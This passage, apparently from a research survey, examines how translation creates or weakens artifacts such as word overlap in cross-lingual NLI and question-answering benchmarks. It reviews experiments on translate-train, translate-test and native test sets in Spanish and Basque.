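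The translated posts made little difference in Hindi, where the F1 score was 84.46 without them and between 84.05 and 85.80 with them. Adding original hateful posts instead raised it as high as 88.48. In Vietnamese, the translated posts lowered the score in every setting. These results would be expected if the model had learned to recognise translations instead of hatred, but also if the translations were poor. Khullar and colleagues blame noise and lost context. For example, the translation system only transliterated some English slurs into Hindi script, and the targets of the hatred were American. Replacing those targets with Indian ones improved the Hindi score in six of seven settings, which supports their explanation. Adding translated non-hateful posts would have been a more direct test, because it would break the link between translation and the hateful label, but they did not try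 this.

Other researchers have created similar imbalances while trying to even out their classes. *Collective moderation of hate, toxicity, and extremity in online discussions* (2023) describes adding round-trip translations (text translated into another language and back) to the rarer classes only. Whether a classifier would learn to use this cue depends partly on length, since translationese is hard to detect in short texts and many social media posts are only a sentence or two long.

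Zhang, Baldridge and He (2019) anticipated the problem when building *PAWS*, a dataset of English sentence pairs with nearly the same words, some of them paraphrases and some not. Swapping words within Wikipedia sentences mostly produced non-paraphrases (88%). Translating sentences into German and back mostly produced paraphrases (94.9%). A model that recognised round-trip translation could have labelled most of these pairs without comparing their meanings.

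Zhang and colleagues therefore also paired word-swapped sentences with round-trip translations of the same source, which put translated text into many non-paraphrase pairs. They randomly reversed the sentence order in the word-swapped pairs "to mask their provenance." These steps weaken the link between origin and label but may not remove it, since an original sentence and its round-trip translation are still usually paraphrases.

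There are thus few documented cases of translation creating a cue. HaloGuard's early design is the only one in which developers observed a classifier relying on the new cue. The others show how easily a dataset can acquire one.

### Translation changes the right answer

Translation sometimes changes the relation between the premise and hypothesis, while the dataset keeps the old label. *Translation Errors Significantly Impact Low-Resource Languages in Cross-Lingual Learning* (Agrawal, Fazili and Jyothi, 2024) gives an Urdu example from XNLI. In the English original, the premise describes a day as "pretty scary" and the hypothesis describes it as relaxing, so the label is "contradiction." The translator took *pretty* to mean "beautiful" and dropped *scary*. A beautiful day may or may not be relaxing, so "neutral" is now a sensible answer, but a model that gives it is marked wrong.

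A label can also become wrong without a clear mistranslation. *KorNLI and KorSTS* (2020) reports a premise in which the English word *sir* was translated as *seonsaengnim*, a respectful Korean form of address for men or women. The hypothesis called the same person "the man," and its Korean translation still specified the gender. The English premise entailed that the person was a man, but the Korean premise did not.

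Wrong labels and weakened cues both lower scores on translated tests, but they call for different remedies. A model that understands the sentences better will recover points lost to weakened cues, but it is more likely to be marked wrong on mislabelled items.

### Does weakening a cue damage the data or repair it?

Overlap was already a shortcut, so a translation that weakens it might improve the dataset. Artetxe and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that reducing the link between high overlap and entailment could count as a benefit if the link is spurious. It would count as one under the standard in *Generating Data to Mitigate Spurious Correlations in Natural Language Inference Datasets* (2022), which assumes that all labels should be equally likely whatever a pair's overlap, hypothesis length or individual words, and measures how far the data departs from that. *Comparable Corpora*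 (2025) takes the opposite view, that NLI depends on word overlap and that separate translation loses "crucial" overlaps.

Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, offer a distinction that helps here. They ask two things about a cue:

- **Necessity:** if an example has both the cue and the label, how likely is the label to change when the cue changes?
- **Sufficiency:** if an example has neither, how likely is adding the cue to produce the label?

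A director's name in a film review is low on both sufficiency and necessity. Word overlap between premise and hypothesis is low on sufficiency but high on necessity. For example, "The doctor was paid by the actor" entails "The actor paid the doctor," but changing *doctor* to *guard* in the hypothesis removes the entailment along with some of the overlap. Even a perfect reader has to notice which words match, so a model that ignored the matches would be worse at the task.

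That estimate of necessity assumes roughly random word replacements, most of which change the meaning. Joshi and colleagues note that a synonym would leave the entailment intact, and a competent translator chooses something close to a synonym. Under good translation, then, overlap behaves more like the director's name, because it falls without changing the right answer. A model that rejects "The kids played in the park" because two words no longer match was already flawed before the translation.

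Translation does less to correct the opposite fault, accepting an entailment merely because the words match. Correcting that requires more high-overlap pairs without entailment, such as those in the HANS test set, but translating premise and hypothesis separately tends to reduce overlap. In the invented example, the share of entailments among high-overlap pairs rose from 73% to 77%. HANS may also exaggerate the fault. Joshi and colleagues found that RoBERTa-large, a stronger successor to BERT, correctly labelled only 56.2% of the non-entailments in HANS, but 93.6% of those in MultiNLI with more than 80% overlap. HANS uses constructions that are rare in MultiNLI, so some of the model's failures there probably come from unfamiliar grammar.

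Training on translated text therefore seems to fix part of the problem while introducing new weaknesses. Artetxe and colleagues found that models trained this way were less easily misled by overlap and negation, but worse with antonyms and numbers. Perhaps translation blurs the exact wording that those skills depend on.

The change damages a test set that compares languages, even if the cue was a flaw. The English items keep their full overlap while the Spanish ones lose some, so a model that relies on overlap will seem worse at Spanish than it is. Putting the English items through a similar translation process would make the comparison fairer, though it would not make the model better at inference.

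## What did the first controlled experiments show?

If translation weakens a cue that a model relies on, training the model on translated text should make it more accurate on translated tests but not on original ones. Artetxe and colleagues tested this prediction in 2020 on two leading models of the time, and both parts held. They attributed the gains largely to word overlap, a plausible explanation that their experiments support only indirectly.

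### Five versions of the same training data

The team used a machine translation system to make four more versions of MultiNLI's English training pairs. For two versions, the system translated the pairs into Spanish or Finnish and then back into English. For the other two, it left them in Spanish or Finnish. In all four, it translated premise and hypothesis separately, as XNLI's human translators did.

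More training data usually helps, and an easy way to get it is to paraphrase existing examples, which is called data augmentation. To rule this out as an explanation, the team replaced the original pairs instead of adding to them. They also gave each sentence one fixed translation, because several MultiNLI pairs can share a premise, and translating it afresh each time might have produced several versions. All five training sets therefore have the same number of pairs and distinct sentences.

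The translation system chose words partly at random, favouring more probable ones, because this had worked better in preliminary experiments than searching for the single most probable translation. This randomness may have affected the results, since it makes the system more likely to translate the same English word differently in a premise and its hypothesis.

Artetxe and colleagues trained RoBERTa, an English-only model, and XLM-R, a multilingual model pretrained on plain text in 100 languages. They trained each model five times on each dataset and averaged the scores. They decided when to stop training by using the same XNLI development items that they used for their main results. This probably inflated all the scores slightly, but it gave no training set an obvious advantage.

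### Gains on XNLI

The table gives average accuracy over XNLI's 15 languages. Under translate-test, the models received XNLI's machine translations into English. In the last column, XLM-R received the test items in their own languages.

| Training data | RoBERTa, translate-test | XLM-R, translate-test | XLM-R, items not translated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original English | 77.7 | 77.9 | 81.0 |
| English, round trip through Spanish | 81.7 | 80.8 | 83.1 |
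| English, round trip through Finnish | 82.3 | 81.3 | 83.2 |
| Machine-translated Spanish | – | 80.0 | 82.9 |
| Machine-translated Finnish | – | 80.5 | 83.4 |

Every translated training set beat the original. The averages understate the effect because they include English, where the test items are original text. With round-trip Finnish data, RoBERTa's English score rose only from 91.2% to 91.4%, while its average over the other 14 languages rose from 76.8% to 81.7%. This shrank the gap between English and the rest from 14.4 points to 9.7. Spanish gained 2.8 points and Hindi 7.1.

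In the middle column, all the test items are in English, yet XLM-R scored higher after training on machine-translated Finnish (80.5%) than after training on original English (77.9%). Switching the training data from round-trip English to machine-translated Finnish lowered the score by 0.8 points, while switching to original English lowered it by 3.4. For this model and test, whether the training text was translated mattered more than what language it was in.

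The test items in the last column are human translations, and none of the training sets contains any human translation, but machine-translated training data still raised scores by about two points. Whatever the models learned from it must therefore apply to both kinds of translation. For example, both kinds have reduced lexical variety, and in both the premise and hypothesis are translated separately. The highest score in the column came from training on Finnish, which is not among XNLI's 15 languages.

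Agrawal and colleagues later repeated part of the experiment with NLLB, an open multilingual translation model. Round-trip training data raised XLM-R's average over the 14 translated languages from 79.9% to 81.7%, while its English score barely changed, from 89.3% to 89.2%. So the gain does not depend on one team's translation system.

### New test items written in Spanish

These results could also mean that translated training data simply makes a model better at languages other than English. To rule that out, Artetxe and colleagues needed an NLI test set originally written in another language. They knew of none, so they made one in Spanish. They took premises from five websites (a newspaper, an economics forum, a celebrity magazine, a literature blog and a consumer magazine), and native speakers wrote an entailed, a neutral and a contradictory hypothesis for each, 2,490 pairs in all. Professional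 translators and a machine translation system then each translated the set into English.

Together with XNLI, this gives original and translated items in both languages. The table shows XLM-R's accuracy on each set, with the range over the four translated training sets.

| Test set | Trained on original English | Trained on translated data | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|
| XNLI, original English | 90.5 | 89.7 to 90.4 | −0.4 |
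| XNLI, human translation into Spanish | 85.5 | 86.5 to 87.5 | +1.6 |
| New set, original Spanish | 81.0 | 80.8 to 81.4 | +0.2 |
| New set, human translation into English | 77.5 | 78.3 to 78.8 | +1.0 |
| New set, machine translation into English | 78.5 | 78.9 to 79.4 | +0.6 |

Training on translated data helped with translated Spanish and translated English, but hardly at all with original Spanish and not at all with original English. Gains from better Spanish should also have appeared on the original Spanish items, and gains from some general benefit of paraphrased data should have appeared on both original sets. RoBERTa showed the same pattern in English, gaining 1.6 to 1.8 points on the human translations and losing 0.2 to 0.7 on the original XNLI items.

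Some of these differences are small. Two of the training sets beat original English by only 0.4 points on the machine-translated items, which Artetxe and colleagues count as a clear gain. Round-trip Spanish data also led by 0.4 points on the original Spanish items, but they don't count that as a clear improvement. Scores varied between training runs with a standard deviation of about 0.3, so a single difference of 0.4 is weak evidence. Their conclusion depends on the consistency of the pattern across test sets and models.

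The control also covers only one language, which resembles English fairly closely. Translating from English into Hindi or Swahili requires more rearranging, and the XNLI gains were larger for those languages, so a native test set in one of them might have produced different results. Native test sets in other languages came later.

Both models also scored slightly higher on machine translations of the new items than on professional translations, so poor translation is not the only thing that makes translated items hard. Professional translators may vary their wording more than a machine does, which would lower overlap even when every sentence is well translated.

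### What the models learned from translated text

To find out how the models had changed, the team ran them on English challenge items from *Stress Test Evaluation for Natural Language Inference* (Naik, Ravichander and colleagues, 2018). Each test alters ordinary text in one specific way. Here are the results for RoBERTa.

| Test | How the items are made | Trained on original English | Trained on round-trip Finnish |
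|---|---|---|---|
| Word overlap | "and true is true" added to the hypothesis | 64.9 | 80.6 |
| Negation | "and false is not true" added to the hypothesis | 59.1 | 67.8 |
| Length | "and true is true" added five times to the premise | 88.4 | 87.7 |
| Spelling | one word of the hypothesis misspelled | 86.5 | 86.6 |
| Antonyms | one word replaced by its opposite | 72.9 | 56.6 |
| Numbers | a quantity changed or qualified | 65.7 | 57.2 |

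Artetxe and colleagues concluded that training on translated data makes models rely less on word overlap and on negation words. The way the tests work suggests that the gains on both may come from one change, that the model no longer rejects an entailment so readily when some words don't match. Adding "and true is true" to a hypothesis reduces overlap without changing the meaning, because the premise usually lacks those words. The models that Naik and colleagues tested mostly responded by calling too many pairs neutral. They did the same on the negation test, where one might have expected them to call too many pairs contradictions. The words added in that test seem to matter mainly because the premise lacks them, and only secondarily because one of them is *not*.

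The antonym test checks for the opposite mistake. "I love the Cinderella story" and "I hate the Cinderella story" differ by one word but contradict each other. About 86% of the errors that Naik and colleagues' models made on this test were false entailments, as expected of models that rely on high overlap. Training on translated data lowered accuracy on the test. RoBERTa's accuracy fell by 16 points, and XLM-R's fell from 78.4% to 60.6% with round-trip Finnish and to 64.3% with machine-translated Finnish. Accuracy should have risen if translated data had reduced reliance on overlap in general.

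A single explanation could cover both the gains and the losses. Translation often gives the premise and hypothesis different words for the same thing, as when *children* in one becomes *kids* in the other. A model trained on such pairs could learn that a changed word may not change the meaning, which would help it with synonyms but mislead it when *love* is replaced by *hate*. Alternatively, the losses may occur because translation garbles too many antonyms and numbers in the training data for the model to learn to handle them. The experiments don't distinguish between these explanations.

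Some further evidence suggests that training on translated data does not generally fix a model's reliance on shortcuts. In *Investigating Transfer Learning in Multilingual Pre-trained Language Models*, Hu, Zhou and colleagues (2021) built Chinese challenge tests, including stress tests and high-overlap pairs like those in HANS. Adding machine-translated Chinese pairs to the training data could greatly lower XLM-R's scores on such tests, whereas adding pairs written in Chinese tended to help.

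### Missing entailments

XNLI's items are divided equally among three classes, so a well-calibrated model should choose each label about a third of the time. The models trained on original English did so on English items, but on translated items they chose "entailment" too rarely and mostly chose "neutral" instead.

| Share labelled as entailment (true share 33.3%) | English items | Other 14 languages |
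|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, translate-test, trained on original English | 33.4% | 23.2% |
| RoBERTa, translate-test, trained on round-trip Finnish | 34.5% | 30.2% |
| XLM-R, items not translated, trained on original English | 32.4% | 27.0% |
| XLM-R, items not translated, trained on round-trip Finnish | 34.3% | 33.1% |
| XLM-R, items not translated, trained on machine-translated Finnish | 33.6% | 30.8% |

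A model that treats low overlap as a sign of non-entailment would behave this way, for the reason given in the previous section's invented example. The shortage is also worse under translate-test, where the items have been translated twice.

Rajaee, Yaghoobzadeh and Pilehvar (2022), in *Looking at the Overlooked*, later gave this account more direct support, though only in English. They trained models on MultiNLI and tested them on SNLI pairs grouped by word overlap. RoBERTa recognised 91.5% of entailments when 60% to 80% of the hypothesis's words were in the premise, but 78.5% when only 20% to 40% were. Its accuracy on non-entailments rose from 84.5% to 93.8% as overlap fell. BERT's accuracy on entailments dropped further, from 85.2% to 64.5%. Three methods for reducing reliance on overlap improved results on HANS but made almost no difference to the low-overlap entailments. Entailments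 that share few words with their premises could also be harder for any reader, which may explain part of the decline.

Their figures also allow a rough check on whether overlap explains the whole shortage. RoBERTa's rates imply that, if the classes were equally common, it would label about 41% of pairs as entailments in the higher overlap range and 30% in the lower one. This drop of about ten points matches the one under translate-test, but it requires overlap to fall by some 40 percentage points. Translation would have to be very disruptive to lower average overlap that much. The estimate is not conclusive, because SNLI is a different dataset and Rajaee and colleagues used a smaller RoBERTa, but it suggests that translation errors or some other change contributed to the shortage.

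Artetxe and colleagues did not measure overlap in the translated items or vary it directly. They inferred its role from the stress tests and the missing entailments. Round-trip translation also changes style, vocabulary and fidelity to the original text, so any of these might produce part of the gain. A direct experiment would translate the same pairs twice with the same system, once with premise and hypothesis together and once separately, then compare overlap and model accuracy.

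### Correcting the balance of labels

The team did test how much of the lost accuracy came from the shortage of entailment labels. A classifier computes a score for each label and chooses the highest. They added a constant to each score, choosing the constants separately for every language:

predicted label = the label *c* with the highest value of z(c) + b(c)

Here z(c) is the model's own score for label *c*, and b(c) is the added constant. The researchers adjusted the constants one label at a time until the model chose each label for the right share of items. Raising the constant for entailment changes items the model had narrowly labeled neutral to entailment, without teaching the model anything about the sentences.

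| Accuracy | Before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, translate-test, original English | 77.7 | 80.6 |
| RoBERTa, translate-test, round-trip Finnish | 82.3 | 82.8 |
| XLM-R, items not translated, original English | 81.0 | 82.4 |
| XLM-R, items not translated, machine-translated Finnish | 83.4 | 83.8 |

For RoBERTa, the correction recovered 2.9 of the 4.6 points gained by training on round-trip Finnish data. For XLM-R, it recovered 1.4 of the 2.4 points gained by training on machine-translated Finnish. So shifting the balance between labels provides around 60% of the benefit of translated training data. The correction did little for models trained on translated data, presumably because training had already shifted their balance.

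After correction, those models still scored higher, by 2.2 points for RoBERTa and 1.4 for XLM-R. A fixed constant can't correct for uneven losses of overlap, and the models may also have learned to handle awkward phrasing or errors.

These corrected scores are too favourable for a fair comparison of methods. The team chose the constants using the label distribution of the items they then scored, which they call "a form of cheating." For their final results, they chose the constants on the development items and applied them to the test items, where the correction added 0.6 points to RoBERTa trained on round-trip Finnish and 0.5 to XLM-R trained on machine-translated Finnish. They did not report this test for models trained on original English, where it mattered most. The correction would probably have worked for those models too, because XNLI's development and test items have the same balance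 of labels and were translated the same way.

### Question answering

If separate translation causes the problem, tests whose parts were translated together should show less of it. Question answering can be used to check this. In the tests that Artetxe and colleagues used, a model receives a paragraph and a question and must pick out the words in the paragraph that answer the question. Here too, a model can use word overlap as a shortcut, because the answer is often near words that also occur in the question.

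The training data came from SQuAD, an English question-answering dataset, and the test data came from two multilingual sets, XQuAD and MLQA. XQuAD's translators worked on each paragraph and its questions together. In *MLQA* (2019), the paragraphs already existed in each language, and the question translators saw the English question and answer along with the relevant target-language sentence and its neighbours. Translators of either set could therefore match a question's wording to its paragraph, which the XNLI translators had no chance to do.

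The gains were indeed smaller. The scores are F1, which here measures how much the words of the predicted answer overlap with those of the correct one.

| Training data | MLQA, translate-test, RoBERTa | MLQA, zero-shot, XLM-R | XQuAD, zero-shot, XLM-R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original English | 61.8 | 72.7 | 79.0 |
| Round trip through Spanish | 62.4 | 72.8 | 79.5 |
| Round trip through Finnish | 62.3 | 72.2 | 78.7 |

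Translated training data helped a little under translate-test and made no consistent difference when XLM-R processed the items in their own languages. Artetxe and colleagues attributed this to the machine translation in translate-test, which translates the paragraph and the question separately and so reintroduces the mismatch that the human translators had avoided.

XLM-R trained on machine-translated Finnish lost 1.9 points on the English part of XQuAD but gained about 0.6 on average in the other ten languages. This fits the pattern, but such a small gain is weak evidence for it. Translated data may also help zero-shot question answering, with noise in the training examples hiding part of the benefit. After translating a paragraph, the team had to locate the answer in it again with word-alignment software, which makes mistakes. The comparison with XNLI changes the task as well as the translation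 procedure, so it can't show that the procedure alone made the difference.

### What this means for the transfer methods

Artetxe and colleagues argued that researchers had overestimated the cross-lingual transfer gap on XNLI, and that moving from original to translated text can reduce performance far more than moving from English to another language. The first claim is well supported, since machine-translated Finnish data narrowed XLM-R's gap between English and the other 14 languages from 10.0 points to 7.3. But most of the gap remained, so these zero-shot results don't fully support the second claim.

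Part of the remaining 7.3 points also reflects problems with the test items rather than language ability. When Agrawal and colleagues had native speakers relabel samples of XNLI, the new labels matched the official ones for 90.5% of the English items but only 66.5% of the Hindi and 60% of the Urdu items. Adding translated training data cannot fix the items where the labels disagree.

The results also call for a new explanation of translate-train, whose original rationale was that a model should train in the language of the test. On the Spanish part of XNLI, XLM-R scored 85.5% with original English training data, 86.9% with machine-translated Finnish and 87.3% with machine-translated Spanish, so the Finnish data gave most of the gain that the Spanish data did. On the new items written in Spanish, the three scores were nearly equal, at 81.0%, 81.1% and 81.3%. This is good evidence about Spanish,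 which XLM-R already handled well, but the team did not train on data translated into Swahili or Urdu, where a model might learn more from seeing the language. Later work with native test sets has taken up that question.

The mismatch had hurt translate-test most, because that method involves two rounds of translation. Translate-train already had a partial remedy because its training data was machine-translated, but nobody had applied the equivalent to translate-test. With round-trip Finnish data and the correction for label balance, RoBERTa's translate-test score on the XNLI test items rose from the published 77.8% to 82.1%. The corresponding zero-shot score for XLM-R, trained on machine-translated Finnish, rose from 80.1% to 82.9%. The gap between the two methods therefore shrank from 2.3 points to 0.8, which shows that the earlier comparison had overstated it.

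The team also described 82.9% as the best overall result published on XNLI, ahead of the 82.4% that XLM-R had reached when trained on machine translations into all the languages at once. That lead depends on which XLM-R results are used. *Unsupervised Cross-lingual Representation Learning at Scale* (2019), which introduced the model, reports 80.9% for zero-shot transfer and 83.6% for training on all the translations. Against those figures, the zero-shot gain is 2.0 points instead of 2.8, and 82.9% is no longer the best result. The Finnish approach still needs only one translation system, while training on all the translations needs one for each of 14 languages.

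Artetxe and colleagues recommended making the English and non-English items in future benchmarks comparable. Developers could write items from scratch in every language, or write them in a language other than English and translate them into English and the other languages. If they start from English, they should translate whole documents so that related sentences stay consistent.

### Was it data augmentation after all?

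The results also cast doubt on an earlier success. *XLDA* (Singh, McCann and colleagues, 2019) had trained multilingual BERT on pairs that mix two languages, such as a German premise with a Hindi hypothesis. Ordinary translate-train for Hindi, with both sentences in Hindi, scored 67.3% on the XNLI development items. Mixed German and Hindi pairs scored 70.6%, even though no training pair was entirely in Hindi. With several helper languages, all 14 languages tested improved by 0.5 to 4.8 points on the test items. Training on many languages without mixing them within a pair helped less.

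Singh and colleagues presented mixing languages within a pair as data augmentation, but Artetxe and colleagues proposed that it works by removing surface patterns. A German premise and a Hindi hypothesis have almost no words in common, so a model can't learn from them that overlap signals entailment. This would explain why mixing languages within a pair matters, which adding data does not explain. Singh and colleagues had noticed something similar in their models' question-answering errors. Asked which halftime performer had previously headlined Super Bowl XLVII, the ordinary model answered Bruno Mars, whose name was closer to the words in the paragraph that matched the question. The model trained on mixed languages correctly answered Beyoncé. Singh and colleagues concluded that translating the paragraph breaks the model's dependence on word similarity.

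Mixed-language training also improved results on original English, raising the score on XNLI's English test items from 81.5% to 83.4% and F1 on SQuAD by up to a point, whereas translated training data brought no clear gain on original text in Artetxe and colleagues' experiments. A mismatch between original and translated text therefore can't fully explain Singh and colleagues' results. The English gains could come from the model relying less on overlap, which might help on original text if the change is drastic enough, or from the extra training data when several helper languages are used. Artetxe and colleagues kept the amount of data fixed in their experiments, but they did not rerun the mixed-language method that way, so their reinterpretation of it remains a hypothesis.

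## Does translate-train teach the language or the artifacts?

Translate-train usually beats zero-shot transfer on XNLI, but much of the gain seems to come from getting used to translated text. On translated Spanish items, training XLM-R on machine-translated Finnish gave most of the gain that training on machine-translated Spanish did. Practice in the target language can also help, since a model trained on Basque pairs has seen how Basque expresses entailment and contradiction, while a model trained on English pairs has to apply what it learned in English. Native test sets, written directly in the target language, help separate the two effects because only practice in the language helps there.

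### What each explanation predicts

On a translated test set, translate-train may have two advantages over zero-shot transfer. The model has practised in the target language, and its training text resembles the test text because both are translations. On a native test set the practice still counts, but zero-shot transfer now has the better match, since it trains on original English and the test items are original too. Roughly:

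gain on a translated test = practice + benefit of matching

gain on a native test = practice − cost of mismatch

If the gain came only from practice in the target language, it would be the same on translated and native tests. If it came only from artifacts, it would vanish or turn negative on native text, and translated training data in any language would work about as well as data in the target language. If it came from both, it would shrink on native text but stay positive. Practice should also help most in languages where the model is weak.

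These equations assume that practice helps equally on both tests, which is only approximately true. Native test sets also differ from translated ones in topic, difficulty and annotation habits.

### Translated and native question answering

A test set translated by the same software as the training data should favour translate-train more than a test set translated by people would. Results from *XTREME* (Hu, Ruder and colleagues, 2020), a benchmark of nine tasks in 40 languages, can be used to check this. *XTREME* tested multilingual BERT (mBERT), an older model pretrained on Wikipedia in 104 languages, on both professional and machine translations of the XQuAD question-answering set. The scores are F1, averaged over ten languages.

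| Method | Human-translated test | Machine-translated test |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot transfer | 62.6 | 59.7 |
| Translate-train | 68.7 | 72.7 |
| Gain from translate-train | +6.1 | +13.0 |

The average gain more than doubles, but Thai distorts it. Translate-train scores 36.9 on the human-translated Thai items and 79.5 on the machine-translated ones, a difference far too large for style to explain. Without Thai, the gains are 7.3 and 10.2 points, so a closer match still seems to add about three points. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), a study of Greek language models, reports a similar effect. Fine-tuned models seemed to beat their base model on maths problems only when the test included items translated by the model family that had produced their training data.

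*XTREME* includes native text from TyDiQA, whose questions were written in each language by people who hadn't seen the answers. These questions share fewer words with their passages than those in XQuAD or MLQA. The table gives mBERT's scores, with accuracy for the first two tasks and F1 for the rest.

| Test set | Zero-shot | Translate-train, one language at a time | Translate-train, all languages together |
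|---|---|---|---|
| XNLI | 65.4 | 74.6 | 75.1 |
| PAWS-X (paraphrases) | 81.9 | 86.3 | 88.9 |
| XQuAD | 64.5 | 70.0 | 72.4 |
| MLQA | 61.4 | 65.6 | 67.6 |
| TyDiQA (native) | 59.7 | 55.1 | 64.2 |

Translate-train helps on all four sets that involve translation, whereas the one-language version loses 4.6 points on TyDiQA, whose questions are native. This contrast seems to support the artifact explanation, but training on all the translations together gains 4.5 points on the same TyDiQA questions (last column), which weakens that support.

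The size of the training set may explain the difference. TyDiQA has 3,696 English training questions, compared with 87,599 for XQuAD and MLQA, so a few bad translations matter more. Misplaced answers are another possible cause. *XTREME* put markup tags around each answer before translating and recovered more than 97% of them, but a recovered answer can still have the wrong boundaries. Training on 1,000 native examples gave an F1 of 58.7, higher than the 55.1 from almost four times as many translated ones.

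Misplaced labels are a general problem in tasks where the answer is a span of text. *Cross-Lingual Transfer for Low-Resource Natural Language Processing* (2025) reports that zero-shot transfer with XLM-R large beat both translation methods at marking what a review comments on. Switching between four translation systems made no significant difference to translate-train, except in Turkish, where one system did worse. NLI avoids misplaced labels because each label applies to a whole sentence pair.

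### Correcting for translated training data

If mismatch hurts translate-train on native text, a model that corrects for it should do better. Yu, Sun and colleagues (2022) built such a model, TEA, in *Translate-Train Embracing Translationese Artifacts*. To check whether the mismatch mattered, they first trained question-answering models in English, Arabic and Finnish on either original text or round-trip translations of it, then tested them on original text in the same language. Training on the translations lowered scores by 11.8% to 21.3%. The training language was the same in both cases, so too little practice in it can't explain the drop, although translation errors may explain part of it.

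Translate-train has no original training text in the target language to compare with the translations. In English, we can get both by translating original text into German and back. Yu and colleagues wanted to learn the difference from such English pairs and apply it to other languages. In one of their examples, "Quantum field theory naturally began" becomes "Quantum field theory, of course, began."

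They tested whether that was feasible by training an XLM-R classifier to tell English originals from round-trip translations. It was 97% accurate on new English text and, without further training, 77% to 91% accurate in eight other languages, where guessing would give 50%. Some traces of translation are therefore shared across languages. However, Google's system produced all the translations in this test, so the classifier may have learned traces specific to that system.

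TEA handles a question and its passage in three steps:

1. XLM-R converts the text into vectors, lists of numbers that represent its meaning and wording.
2. If the text is original, a small extra network shifts its vectors towards those that a translated version would have. Translated text skips this step.
3. A final layer uses the vectors to pick out the answer.

All parts train together on the sum of three losses, which measure how far the model is from what its developers want:

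loss = answer errors on original English + answer errors on translated text + Σ [1 − cos(shifted original, round-trip translation)]

The first loss trains the model to answer English questions after the shift, and the second trains it to answer translated questions without the shift. The third compares each shifted English original with its round-trip translation. It falls as their cosine similarity (cos) rises toward 1, the value for two vectors that point the same way. At test time, native Finnish questions go through the shift, even though the model saw original text only in English during training.

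Yu and colleagues shifted the vectors of original text towards those of translated text because most of the training data was translated, so the final layer was trained mostly on vectors of translated text. Shifting in the opposite direction also helped, but less.

They compared TEA with ordinary translate-train and three other ways of handling the mismatch on TyDiQA. Tagging adds a marker to translated training text. Two-stage training uses all the data first and then only the originals. Gradient reversal trains the model to produce vectors that do not reveal whether a text is translated. The scores are averages over eight languages, and an exact match means the predicted answer is identical to the correct one.

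| Method | Exact match | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary translate-train | 56.2 | 73.2 |
| Tagging | 56.5 | 73.2 |
| Two-stage training | 57.6 | 73.3 |
| Gradient reversal | 57.6 | 73.7 |
| TEA | 58.6 | 74.7 |

TEA beats tagging by 2.1 points of exact match and 1.5 of F1. Its extra data and parameters don't account for this, because adding either to ordinary translate-train raised exact match by less than half a point. TEA's effect varies widely between languages. Compared with ordinary translate-train, it raised exact match by 8.0 points in Swahili and 5.6 in Bengali, but lowered it by 1.5 in Arabic and 1.1 in Indonesian.

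The evidence that TEA corrects for translationese in particular is weaker. Its third loss rewards the model for representing two wordings of the same text alike, which might help even if neither wording were a translation. Pairing originals with human paraphrases would test this. The results also depend on the details of the set-up. Most of the gain disappeared with a simpler network for the shift, and the team's own version of ordinary translate-train scored 12.7 points higher on exact match than an earlier published one. Still, all four corrections at least matched ordinary translate-train on both measures, so the mismatch probably does hurt translate-train somewhat on native text. The comparison has no zero-shot baseline, so we can't tell from it how much translate-train gained from practice.

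### Basque on three test sets

XNLIeu, the Basque version of XNLI, allows a more direct comparison. Heredia and colleagues tested each model on the machine-translated items, on the same items post-edited by professionals, and on 621 native pairs. For translate-train, they translated all of MultiNLI into Basque with the same machine translation system used for the test items. The table shows accuracy under zero-shot transfer, then under translate-train, with the gain in brackets. IXAmBERT is a small multilingual model that covers Basque.

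| Model | Post-edited | Machine-translated | Native |
|---|---|---|---|
| XLM-R large | 81.1 → 83.8 (+2.7) | 75.4 → 79.9 (+4.5) | 73.8 → 76.4 (+2.6) |
| IXAmBERT | 72.5 → 75.9 (+3.4) | 67.3 → 71.3 (+4.0) | 64.0 → 65.6 (+1.6) |
| mBERT | 60.1 → 74.8 (+14.7) | 57.9 → 71.3 (+13.4) | 52.4 → 62.8 (+10.4) |
| Average gain | +6.9 | +7.3 | +4.9 |

The gain is smaller on native text than on post-edited items but still positive for every model, as one would expect if both explanations were partly right. On average it shrinks by about two points, to roughly 70% of its size on post-edited items. Heredia and colleagues attribute mBERT's large gains to how little Basque was in its pretraining data, which fits the practice explanation.

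A model trained only on Basque text provides further evidence that models can learn something usable from translated data. Because it could not learn from English pairs, it learned NLI only from the translations, yet it scored 75.2% on the native set, higher than XLM-R large under zero-shot transfer.

The native set is too small to support a firm conclusion about XLM-R large. The model's gain of 2.6 points amounts to 16 of the 621 pairs, and its translate-train score varied between training runs with a standard deviation of 1.3 points, so 2.7 and 2.6 could easily be this close by chance. mBERT's gain of 10.4 points, about 65 pairs, is much more reliable.

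A more serious problem is that the native set was written in Basque by people trying to avoid familiar cues such as negation, so it differs from the translated sets in two ways at once. Word overlap is also a weaker cue in the native set, because contradictions share about as many words with their premises as entailments do. A model trained on translated data can learn directly that Basque negation words signal contradiction, whereas a zero-shot model has to transfer that cue from English. Translate-train performance may therefore drop more when the cue is missing, even if the model has no trouble with original Basque.

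The errors of the best model, XLM-R large under translate-train, are consistent with this. Its F1 for entailments fell from 83.0 on the post-edited set to 71.2 on the native set, a larger drop than for contradictions (87.7 to 80.3) or neutral pairs (80.7 to 73.9). The likely cue for entailment is a short hypothesis that repeats the premise. Three generative models that were prompted without any NLI training did about as well on native pairs as on post-edited ones. They had no training examples from which to learn the cues, but they also scored only around 50% and may have been too weak to show a difference.

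### Training in a third language

Heredia and colleagues also trained a smaller model, XLM-R base, on machine translations of MultiNLI into 14 other languages. None of this data is in Basque, so practice in Basque can't explain any advantage on translated test items.

| Training data | Post-edited | Machine-translated | Native |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original English | 73.4 | 69.0 | 65.3 |
| Translated into Arabic | 73.9 | 71.2 | 61.9 |
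| Translated into Spanish | 73.7 | 70.3 | 65.0 |
| Translated into Urdu | 66.5 | 65.0 | 56.0 |
| Average of the 13 languages other than Urdu | 73.2 | 70.2 | 63.1 |
| Languages that beat English | 6 of 14 | 12 of 14 | 0 of 14 |

Most of the translated datasets beat original English on machine-translated items, and about half match or beat it on post-edited ones, but none matches it on native text. Arabic has the best score on both translated sets and trails English by 3.4 points on the native one. Urdu scores poorly on all three, perhaps because of poor translation, so the average excludes it.

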